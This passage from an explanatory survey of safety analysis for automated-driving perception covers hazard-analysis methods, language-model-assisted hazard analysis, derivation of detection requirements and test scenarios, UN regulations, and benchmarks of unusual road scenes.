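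The KITTI results are the least reliable. The reference distances came from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disrupted the scanner as well as the cameras. Only 37 per cent of the pixels in the outlined areas had a reference distance, compared with 46 per cent overall. None of the six algorithms learned from data, so the ratios may not hold for the neural networks that cars now use.

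The experiment shows that hazards on the list tend to be difficult for software, but it provides little evidence about hazards missing from the list. It also had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist, so some of the success may be due to the experts' general knowledge.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger want to replace a million kilometres of test driving with "the right 100 km" (*ERCIM News*). A checklist could help engineers choose those kilometres, but not estimate how often the scenes along them occur. By 2023, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries, and the project had led to WildDash, a collection of difficult road images (Zendel, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, 2023).

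### HILLS, a version for systems that learn

CV-HAZOP treats the algorithm as one of seven locations. In a system that learns from data, many errors begin earlier, when people collect and label images. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that applies HAZOP separately to the whole machine, the development of its learned software and the inside of the neural network.

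Qi and colleagues tried HILLS on an underwater vehicle that uses camera images to find a dock. When analysing the whole vehicle, they applied the guide word "no" to the action that should follow when the camera sends data to the classifier. If the data stop and the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it off course. One remedy is an acoustic guidance system, which does not depend on the camera.

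For the development process, they redefined existing guide words, so that "less" refers to too little data, and added new ones such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". Using "wrong label", they identified human labelling mistakes as a cause of poor accuracy and checking the labels as one remedy. They also found that badly chosen settings inside the network could discard useful information from an image.

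The separate analyses help engineers trace a missed dock back to a mislabelled photograph. But some of the advice about the neural network is too vague to act on, such as using deeper layers when the network extracts features imprecisely. Qi and colleagues also drew a network of probabilities linking causes and remedies, but its numbers are only illustrative. They did not measure how many real failures HILLS finds or misses.

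### FMEA and the missed lorry

In FMEA, analysts take one part at a time, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects. They usually rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number (Adee, 2023, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, doctoral thesis).

For the missed lorry, the part might be the camera's detection software, the failure that it reports no object, and the effect a collision at motorway speed. With invented ratings of 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, the risk priority number is 270. If engineers add a lidar that can reveal the camera's misses, they might lower the detection rating to 3, which would reduce the risk priority number to 90.

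Multiplying the ratings can hide important differences. A needless warning chime with ratings of 3, 9 and 10 also scores 270, although it is far less serious than a collision. Adee mainly criticises FMEA for considering only single failures. The lorry's lower rating is based on the assumption that the lidar works when the camera fails, and analysts cannot use FMEA to examine a scene that makes both fail.

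### A fault tree and the cost of a shared cause

A fault tree can represent two failures occurring at once. Analysts put the unwanted event at the top and connect it to its causes through gates. An AND gate requires all its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. For the lorry, the top event is "no sensor reports the lorry", and an AND gate below it joins "camera misses" and "lidar misses".

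Suppose each of two sensors misses one stationary lorry in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same lorry is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one encounter in 10,000 takes place in spray so thick that both sensors always miss. To keep each sensor's overall miss rate at one in 1,000, its miss rate outside the spray must be about 0.0009. If *c* is the share of encounters in thick spray and *r* is each sensor's miss rate in other conditions, the probability that both miss is

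*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.0001008.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Lorries missed |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, independent misses | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two sensors, one shared cause | About 1 in 9,900 |

The second sensor now reduces misses by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000, although neither sensor has become worse on its own. Improving the sensors' clear-weather performance would hardly help, because the spray accounts for more than 99 per cent of the joint misses. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help much either, so the engineers have to find the spray problem and deal with it.

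Once they know about the spray, they can add it to the tree as a separate cause, joined to the top event by an OR gate. Adee's example of an emergency signal with two sensors and one power supply has the same structure. The signal fails if both sensors fail or if the shared power supply fails.

ISO 21448 accounts for this problem in a passage about a system that fuses two diverse sensors, reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). Developers can relax the validation targets for insufficiencies that cause harm only in combination, but the relaxation depends on how independent the insufficiencies are. In the example above, a developer who assumed full independence would underestimate the joint misses by a factor of about 100.

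Adee also points out that a standard fault tree treats each event as either happening or not, and each cause as certain to produce its effect. But spray varies in thickness, and the same amount may hide one lorry but not another. Extensions of the method can represent some of this dependence and uncertainty, but analysts must first know which events share a cause.

### STPA and a brake command that never comes

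Fault trees cover only accidents in which something goes wrong in a part, while STPA also covers those in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes STPA's basic unit as a control loop, in which a controller acts on a process through actuators and gets feedback from sensors.

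Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent, then draw the control loops. They check each command for four kinds of error, which for the lorry would be:

- the car does not brake for the lorry;
- it brakes when the lane is clear;
- it brakes too late;
- it starts braking but stops too soon.

Finally, they look for the causes of each error. The fourth error could occur if the system detects the lorry, starts to brake and then loses track of it in spray. The system would pass a test that only checked whether it had detected the lorry.

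Adee reproduces a similar example from ISO 21448, in which a motorway pilot gives no brake command before a collision because it has inadequate information about an obstacle's position or speed. Possible causes include a blocked or badly mounted sensor and a message delayed by heavy traffic on the car's data network. Adee objects that STPA has no way to represent how likely each cause is to produce its effect.

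Comparisons of the effort these methods take are inconsistent. Qi and colleagues, citing a study of emergency braking, describe HAZOP as easier to carry out and explain than STPA. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* cites work on a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives. A faster method may still be worse if it misses more hazards.

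### The search that ISO 21448 requires

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires the developer to search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The developer has already identified the hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake, and is looking for its causes. The standard has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for foreseeable misuse, which needs its own analysis of human behaviour.

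In the lorry case, a sensor analysis might identify an unlit trailer at night as a triggering condition. A planning analysis might reveal a rule that ignores stationary objects at high speed, which designers could have added to stop the car from braking for bridges and signs. These causes need different remedies because a better camera would not change the rule.

The developer then judges whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, clause 8 describes remedies such as better sensors, a narrower operational design domain or a handover to the driver. If it is, the developer starts planning the tests.

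Clause 7 does not prescribe a method, though Adee reports that the standard refers to adapted forms of fault trees, FMEA and STPA. He objects that it gives no argument that these methods together find every relevant cause, and that it does not feed newly discovered conditions back into the analysis. The second criticism seems overstated, because the standard lists lessons learnt among the inputs to the search and, as Betschinske and colleagues note, requires developers to monitor vehicles in service. But it leaves developers to decide how a new observation should change the analysis.

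### Bayesian networks that learn from missed detections

Adee proposes making that change with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table for each effect gives its probability under each combination of causes. Unlike a simple fault tree, it can represent that rain often, but not always, makes a road reflective.

He tested the idea on a car with four lidars and a neural network that detected other cars, mostly on European motorways. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped gather the expert knowledge. In the resulting diagram, weather affects the road surface and the light, which both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (one object hiding another) and truncation (an object partly outside the sensor's view) then affect the chance of a missed car. The recorded data supplied the probabilities.

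To look for causes the experts had left out, the software marked records that were improbable under the network. It flagged a scene for the experts to examine if more than 5 per cent of the scene's records were marked. The experts saw a possible new cause in slightly more than half of the scenes flagged for missed detections and attributed the rest to chance. They mentioned heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each, and cars carried on trailers five times.

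Adee then added some of the suggested causes to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density as a cause of missed detections reduced the number by about 25 per cent, and adding it as a cause of occlusion reduced the number by about 50 per cent. Adding whether the other vehicle was parked or moving raised the number by 29 per cent, so the experts rejected that cause.

The new cause also changed some estimates. In one area ahead and to the side of the car, the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle was 0.79 before Adee corrected for traffic density and 0.95 afterwards. A developer with a limit of 0.8 would have accepted the first figure and rejected the second.

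The case study is useful because it documents a common condition, traffic density, that the expert analysis left out of its first diagram. But the method depends on labelled data. Adee did not test vehicle dimensions, apparently for lack of labels, although experts had mentioned them as often as traffic. The data were also lopsided, with 199,645 records from motorways and 863 from towns, so the effect of town driving remained uncertain.

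### Deriving disturbances from sensor physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has a safety evaluation framework for automated driving that relies less on recorded failures. It separates disturbances of perception from those of traffic and of vehicle control. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same division.

For perception, analysts follow the signal through each sensor and work out what could weaken it, add noise or create a false signal. With lidar, they follow a pulse from the laser through the sensor's cover and the air to a lorry and back. Dirt on the cover, fog and a dark trailer can each weaken the return. Analysts trace radar echoes and the light that reaches a camera in the same way.

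Analysts can also use physics to find dangerous combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded. Under the fog relation used by Possenti and colleagues, a lorry at half the visibility distance returns 2 per cent of the intensity it would return in clear air. If its surface also reflects only a tenth as much light as an ordinary lorry's, the return falls to 0.2 per cent of what an ordinary lorry would return in clear air. Either condition alone might be tolerable, but together they could push the signal below what the sensor can detect.

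The method is most complete where engineers understand the physics well, but it does not cover errors in interpreting what the sensors detect. Analysts who traced only the sensor signal would have found nothing wrong in the case of the Tesla behind the lorry loaded with traffic lights.

### The limits of expert imagination

One objection to all these methods is that experts list only what they can imagine. Guide words partly address this by making analysts consider combinations they would otherwise skip. Zendel and colleagues say that even guide words that fitted a location poorly led to ideas that would have been hard to find otherwise. This is their impression, since they did not compare guide words with free brainstorming.

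Guide words also tend to produce general entries. "Where else", applied to an object's position, might lead to "an object appears in an unexpected place". An engineer would still have to think of the specific case of traffic lights on the back of a lorry, which is much easier after seeing the video.

Using several analysts also helps, because one may notice hazards that another has missed, but analysts with similar training can miss the same ones. As with the Good–Turing estimate, a large share of hazards found by only one analyst would suggest that many more remain. *CV-HAZOP* reports the merged total but not how many entries each analyst found alone, so readers cannot make this estimate.

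The best reply is to keep updating the list. Zendel and colleagues planned from the start to add lessons from tests and from systems in service. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) similarly suggests that analysts could take their categories of deviation from model testing, deliberate attacks and field tests. Adee's traffic-density result shows that this can work, but analysts will add some hazards only after a vehicle has encountered them.

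### Language models as analysts

Few teams that build products with machine learning carry out these analyses. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, attribute this to the time and highly experienced experts the analyses require. They propose that large language models do part of a modified STPA, with people checking the critical steps.

Researchers had already begun to use language models for STPA. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes using ChatGPT to analyze automatic emergency braking. In the simplest arrangement, experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT carried out the rest of the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy, as checked against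 analyses of real systems.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a program that reduces the risk that a model will skip a possibility. The program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. This guarantees an answer in every slot, but the answer may be wrong, and a controller that the model left out at the start gets no slots.

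Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the program itself to see whether they would arrive at its 29 safety principles. A stronger pair of models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Because these principles concern an analysis tool, the results don't show how many road hazards the models would find.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, from tests of nine language models on industrial hazard analyses under ISO 26262. Its collection contains 3,000 cases, all about a vehicle that produces unintended drive force. The models had to describe the hazard in a given situation and then rate its risk. Experts had already done both, and two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90 per cent of the time before settling their differences.

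The models were good at naming who could be hurt, scoring close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were much worse at matching the experts' account of how the malfunction leads to danger, where the best score was 0.20. Wu and colleagues had another language model assign these scores, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of certified engineers.

The models also rated risk poorly. ISO 26262 combines severity, exposure and controllability into one of five classes. QM calls for no special safety requirements under the standard, and the other four run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The best model had a macro-F1 score of 0.261 for these classes, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each class and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

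Underrating is the most worrying error because it can remove a hazard from further safety work. After seeing three examples, the models gave a QM rating to 14.9 per cent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues also told them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 per cent. For class C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Newer models may do better, but in these tests a written explanation did not indicate a safer rating.

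These figures concern faults in a drive system, and the models received each situation as input. A perception analyst must also come up with the situations, and *SAFARI* does not measure how often a model would fail to suggest the spray or the unlit trailer.

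## Writing perception requirements and test scenarios

Hazard analysis produces statements such as "the car does not brake for an object in its lane". Engineers can't test a car against that statement because it doesn't specify the object, its distance or the weather. A requirement specifies these details, and a test scenario describes a scene in which engineers can check the requirement.

An automated car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway might approach a box 30 cm high that has fallen from a lorry. Lost cargo is difficult for perception systems because it is small and can have almost any shape. The section on image and sensor datasets of unusual scenes covers collections of such objects.

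### Deriving the detection distance

The car's speed, *v*, is 36.1 metres per second. Suppose that *t* = 0.5 seconds pass between the first reliable detection and full braking, and that the car then slows at *a* = 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≈ 18 + 109 = 127 m.

At 127 m the box spans about 0.14 degrees from top to bottom. A camera with 60 pixels per degree, roughly the sharpness of normal human eyesight, records it as about 8 pixels high.

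A first version of the requirement might read: "On a dry, straight motorway in daylight, the perception system shall report any stationary object at least 30 cm high in the car's lane before the car comes within 127 m of it, and shall keep reporting it until the car has stopped." The last part rules out a system that detects the box, starts to brake and then loses track of it.

This version still needs a limit on position errors. At 127 m, an error of one degree in direction moves the box 2.2 m sideways, far enough to place it in the next lane. The requirement also needs a limit on false reports, because a system that reported a box everywhere would meet the current version. The half-second must also cover the software's own checks. A tracker that waits for three more images at ten images a second uses 0.3 seconds of it.

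Late detection is costly. If the system first reports the box at 100 m, the car hits it at about 64 km/h.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a similar distance in law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h without continuous driver input. A system approved for 130 km/h must have a forward detection range of at least 150 m, based on braking at 5 m/s². Braking at that rate takes 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or slightly more than half a second, for the delay. The regulation classes harder braking as an emergency manoeuvre, so the car in the example would need an emergency manoeuvre every time it met a box at 127 m.

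A car that meets the 150 m rule may still fail to detect the box at that distance, because the official testers check the range with a road user, and even a child is much taller than 30 cm. Regulation 157 also requires the car to stop for a "blocked lane of travel", but its definitions give no minimum size for whatever blocks the lane. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the 30 cm figure and justify it.

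### Three levels of scenario

The requirement applies only to a dry, straight road in daylight, but the car's operational design domain (ODD) is probably wider. ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, groups their attributes into scenery (such as lanes and curves), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). Engineers can go through these groups to find which conditions a scenario should vary.

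Engineers then write the scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "An automated car on a motorway approaches cargo lying in its lane." A logical scenario gives each attribute a range. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the only kind engineers can run. The ranges below are invented.

| Attribute | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
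|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 60–130 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Height of the box | 15–60 cm | 30 cm |
| Braking the road allows | 4–6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance at which light reveals the box | 60–200 m | 200 m |
| Curve radius | 500 m to straight | Straight |

### Varying rain, light and curves

If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h needs 181 m to stop. The system must therefore report the box while it is less than 6 pixels high. If the system still cannot detect the box beyond 127 m, the car can travel at no more than about 108 km/h if it is to stop in time. Rain would lower this limit further, because it also weakens lidar returns and blurs camera images.

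Suppose that at night the camera cannot detect a dark box until the headlamps light it at 60 m. More pixels would not increase this distance, because the unlit box has too little contrast with the road.

On a curve, a solid barrier along the inside can hide the box. The car can see roughly √(8*Rm*) along the lane, where *R* is the radius of the curve and *m* is the distance from the car's path to the barrier. With a radius of 500 m and a barrier 3 m from the path, the box comes into view at about 110 m, however good the sensors are.

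| Conditions | Distance at which the system detects the box | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight, straight | 127 m | 130 km/h |
| Dry, daylight, curve | 110 m | 120 km/h |
| Wet, daylight, straight | 127 m | 108 km/h |
| Dry, night, straight | 60 m | 86 km/h |
| Wet, night, straight | 60 m | 72 km/h |

The developer can fit better sensors, reduce the car's speed or exclude some conditions from the ODD. Better sensors would not help with the barrier, and excluding every wet night would make the system much less useful. Regulation 157 requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability.

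To do this, the car has to estimate how far away it would detect a box, even though there is no box on the road. In the regulation's example of a self-check, the system confirms that it has detected some object at or beyond its declared range since starting. But detecting a lorry at 150 m is weak evidence that the system would detect a small box at the same distance.

### Covering the parameter ranges

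Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 concrete scenarios. Engineers can instead cover every pair of values, such as "night" with "wet road", in as few as 25 tests.

Each of these 25 tests contains 20 combinations of three values, so the whole set covers 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations, or 20 per cent. A wet night on a tight curve could easily be missing. Engineers therefore need to add tests for the combinations that hazard analysis or sensor physics suggests are dangerous.

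Tests that cover every listed attribute would still miss any attribute left off the list. The table above has no entry for colour, so a white box and a grey box on grey asphalt would count as the same test. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this problem for the three types of scenario that Regulation 157 uses to set benchmarks. It compares how simulated drivers perform in scenarios recorded in real traffic and in versions of the same scenarios reduced to a few parameters. The comparison shows that the choice of parameters affects the assessment, so choosing them is a safety decision.

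### Acceptance criteria

A single concrete test can have a simple pass criterion, such as whether the car stops before reaching a box. Some regulations, such as the US rule on automatic emergency braking, require cars to pass a fixed set of track tests. But a car that stops once might fail on the next attempt, so developers also need a criterion for how often it is allowed to fail.

Suppose the developer accepts at most one missed box in 1,000 encounters. By the "rule of three" used earlier for test mileage, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires the system to detect the box in every one of about 3,000 encounters. That is too many runs for most test tracks, so most of the encounters would have to come from simulation or recorded data. As with test mileage, the result would apply only to the mix of conditions in the test.

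### Using human vision as the standard

The figure of one in 1,000 was arbitrary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less arbitrary standard based on human vision. If a change in an image does not affect people's decisions about it, the change should not affect the software's decisions either.

To apply this rule, they used a score, Δᵥ, to measure how much an image has changed. The score is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise, it is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information has survived, so a score near 1 means little is left.

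About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment in which they saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, after checking against the CV-HAZOP list that each could be hazardous. For each kind, they found the score at which people's accuracy began to fall significantly. This limit was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

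Within these limits, they set two requirements:

- the software must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals;
- the software must give a changed image the same label as the original at least as often as it does when the change is tiny.

Developers can check the requirement for consistent labels without knowing the correct ones, which makes it useful for large collections of unlabelled road images.

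Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some of these failures were inconclusive. When random noise was added, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. This drop of 0.45 percentage points was smaller than its standard error of 0.61 points, so the test neither proved compliance nor showed a real decline. Other results were clearer, such as the fall in accuracy of one classifier for very small images from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

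Both requirements are relative, so poor software can meet them. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier labels about one in three images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, and still meets the accuracy requirement. A developer would therefore also need an absolute requirement, such as detecting the box by 127 m.

The limits also depend on the images and the task. The human limit for contrast was 0.77 with ordinary photographs and 0.63 with the very small images. A developer would have to repeat the experiment with distant boxes on roads, because recognising a car in a photograph is a different task.

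Drivers might miss a dark box at night, and a requirement based only on human vision would then allow the car to miss it too. Such a requirement is too lenient if a lidar could have detected the box in time.

### From detection errors to the behaviour of the car

Another approach starts from what the whole car must do. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a Caltech thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, calculates the probability that a car whose detector sometimes makes mistakes will obey a rule.

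In the chapter's example, a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. The detector's error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the detector reports each class of object for each true class. Because the planner's response to every report is known, the matrix determines the probability of each possible move by the car. Software combines these probabilities to calculate how likely the car is to obey the rule for the whole drive.

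The same method works for the box. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a box and must not stop if the lane is clear. Suppose detector A has this confusion matrix for a single image:

| | Box in the lane | Lane clear |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a box | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Detector reports nothing | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Detector B is more sensitive. It reports 99 per cent of boxes but also gives a false report in 10 per cent of images of a clear lane. Each detector gets three images before the car reaches the 127 m point.

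If the planner brakes after any report, a car with detector A fails to brake for a box only when the detector misses it in all three images, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. In a clear lane, the car correctly keeps going only if the detector makes no false report in any of the three images, which has a probability of 0.98³, or about 0.941. The table gives the results for both detectors, with this planner and with one that waits for two reports.

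| Detector | Planner brakes after | Car stops for a box | Car continues in a clear lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One report | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| B | One report | More than 99.99% | 72.9% |
| A | Two reports | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| B | Two reports | 99.97% | 97.2% |

The more sensitive detector makes the car stop needlessly in more than a quarter of clear lanes when the planner brakes after one report. Badithela and colleagues similarly found that maximising the share of pedestrians detected may not make the whole system safer. But detector B with the stricter planner does better on both counts than detector A with the simpler one. A developer therefore cannot set a sensible error rate for the detector without knowing how the planner will use its reports.

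These calculations treat the three images as independent. In practice, a grey box that blends into the road in one image will probably do so in the next. If detector A always found a box in all three images or in none, it would find only 90 per cent of boxes with either planner. The chapter's model has the same weakness, because it applies the matrix independently at every step. It also assumes that nothing around the car moves and that the system locates every object perfectly.

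Badithela and colleagues also propose replacing the classes in the confusion matrix with conditions that matter to the planner. An ordinary matrix counts a box labelled as a tyre as an error, although the car should brake for either. A matrix with the conditions "brake" and "do not brake" would not count this harmless mistake.

### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions

Regulation 157 takes a third approach and sets a requirement on collisions. An active system must not cause any that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Testers need definitions of "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" before they can test a car against this requirement.

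The regulation defines a collision as "preventable" if a simulated human driver would avoid it, and the automated system must avoid any such collision. The regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre.

In one of them, the fuzzy safety model, the driver brakes gently early to avoid braking harshly later, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) explains. In the settings listed in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² for comfort and at up to 6 m/s² if necessary, and takes about half a second to reach full braking.

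The three types of event involve other vehicles, but the same settings can be used to estimate roughly how the simulated driver would respond to the box. From 130 km/h, the driver would need about 144 m to stop. If a lorry ahead changed lanes and revealed the box at 135 m, the driver would hit it, but the automated car in the example would stop in 127 m.

The manufacturer could not use the simulated driver to excuse a collision at 135 m, because Regulation 157 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. A larger problem is that the model's settings cover reaction and braking but not eyesight. The calculation starts when the driver notices the danger, so it cannot show whether a competent driver would have seen the box. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could help determine this.

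Whether a scenario is foreseeable depends on how often it occurs. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses driving data to calculate which parameter values count as foreseeable in three kinds of motorway scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in. The result depends on a threshold, and the paper leaves choosing the right value to future work.

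The choice of threshold matters greatly for rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a car meets a box in its lane once every 100,000 km. If a quarter of these encounters happen at night, a tenth in rain and a twentieth on a tight curve, and these conditions are independent, the car meets a box under all three conditions once every 80 million km. At the German average of 13,341 km a year, one driver would meet such a scene about once in 6,000 years, but a fleet of a million cars would meet it about 170 times a year. The fleet's manufacturer should count the scene as foreseeable, even though almost no individual driver would expect it.

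### UN rules for automated driving in late 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved broader rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

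The forum approved two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), members established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, and China, the European Union, Japan and the United States were among those that voted for it. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country is expected to start bringing it into national law and must give notice if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

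The other text, a UN Regulation under which countries can approve vehicles, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty's members have six months to object from the date of a United Nations (2026) notice, 30 July. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, introduced by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

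The new UN rules contain fewer fixed limits than Regulation 157. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to apply this comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better.

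This flexibility suits systems that work in very different places, since a detection range for motorways would make little sense for a slow delivery vehicle. But two manufacturers could also set different minimum heights for the lost cargo their systems must detect, and both could present a reasonable case. The experts who drafted the rules faced a similar question when one proposal would have counted animals as road users. Some of them asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until after the vote.

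### What engineers report about testing

Manufacturers will choose many of their own scenarios and criteria, so it matters whether engineers think their current methods are good enough. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed people who test or study automated driving systems. After discussing the subject with four professionals, they wrote a survey of 107 questions. They sent 5,200 emails, mostly to addresses found on the software-sharing site GitHub, and received 206 responses. They kept 90 after removing incomplete and unsuitable ones, and added 10 from a pilot.

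Liao and colleagues then put open questions to 27 participants who had given particularly high or low ratings and were willing to continue. The participants explained why they found current methods lacking, and the researchers summarised their answers as seven demands, including more diverse corner cases, more comprehensive test criteria and a smaller gap between simulation and real roads.

The sample limits what these answers show about industry. About 59 per cent of the participants worked at research institutes, and only about 4 per cent of the emails led to any response. Liao and colleagues also selected people with extreme ratings for the follow-up, so those with strong complaints may be overrepresented in it.

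A larger or more balanced survey would still record only opinions. Engineers can report that their tests seem too uniform, but not how many dangerous scenes the tests leave out or whether more varied tests would prevent accidents. They also cannot report a missing requirement that nobody has noticed. A team that never considered objects lower than a car's bumper could sincerely call its requirements complete. Researchers could look for such gaps by comparing a company's written requirements with the scenes in which its vehicles later failed.

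## Image and sensor datasets of unusual scenes

Engineers can also look for gaps by testing their software on scenes that others chose. Since 2016, researchers have published many collections of unusual road scenes, each with correct labels and a scoring rule. These collections serve as benchmarks because different teams can run their software on the same scenes and compare results.

Most of these benchmarks concern objects lying on the road. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

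### Staged, pasted, mined and generated scenes

Lost and Found (2016), one of the first such benchmarks, consists of staged scenes with objects placed on the road. Its test set has 1,068 labelled images from five streets. Staging gives real images of real objects, but safety limits what researchers can stage. For their dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues used a quiet road with a spotter at each end, drove no faster than 50 km/h and removed the object whenever a vehicle approached. Staged scenes therefore contain little traffic. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) adds that staged scenes rarely include moving or partly hidden objects.

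WildDash, a dataset developed from the CV-HAZOP checklist, contains road images that are difficult for software, whether or not they show a strange object. Its coverage depends on which difficulties experts listed in the checklist.

Fishyscapes (2019) introduced a cheaper method, pasting objects from unrelated photographs into ordinary street images to make 1,000 test images for one part of the benchmark. Pasting leaves traces, such as mismatched lighting, and software may learn to detect these traces instead of unusual objects. The risk is greater because many developers also train their detectors on pasted objects.

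SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one set of 100 test images from the web and another of staged obstacles, some photographed at night or in snow. Web images probably overrepresent large, obvious objects, because people tend to post pictures of things they noticed.

CODA (2022) collects 1,500 scenes mined from three existing driving datasets. Mined scenes have realistic surroundings, but Nekrasov and colleagues point out that some of CODA's "unusual" objects, such as traffic cones, may also appear in the training data.

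Newer mining methods use language models, and their selection rules introduce other biases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a model to extract scene elements from written descriptions and give each a rarity score, which is higher when fewer descriptions mention the element. After ranking and manual checks, the researchers chose 1,000 scenes. An object that every annotator overlooked would get no score. *nuReasoning* (2026) keeps a clip only if the unusual element clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake. This removes harmless oddities, but it would also remove a clip in which the driver narrowly missed a hazard without noticing it.

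ExceptionDrive uses the most recent method, which is to generate the hazard with an image-editing model. This allows scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, but the model limits how realistic the hazard looks.

### From a score to an alarm

Most of these benchmarks test the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The usual starting point is a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a known class such as "road", "car" or "person". Detection then takes three steps:

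1. For each pixel, the network gives every known class a probability.
2. A formula turns these probabilities into one score for how unusual the pixel is. The simplest formula is 1 minus the highest probability.
3. The software flags the pixel if its score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the network assigns a road pixel a 97 per cent probability of being "road", which gives a score of 0.03. It assigns an armchair pixel 55 per cent for "road" and 30 per cent for "car", which gives a score of 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 separates the two. But if the network assigns the armchair pixel 95 per cent for "road", the score is only 0.05 and the software misses the armchair. Networks often make such confident mistakes, so the simplest formula performs poorly.

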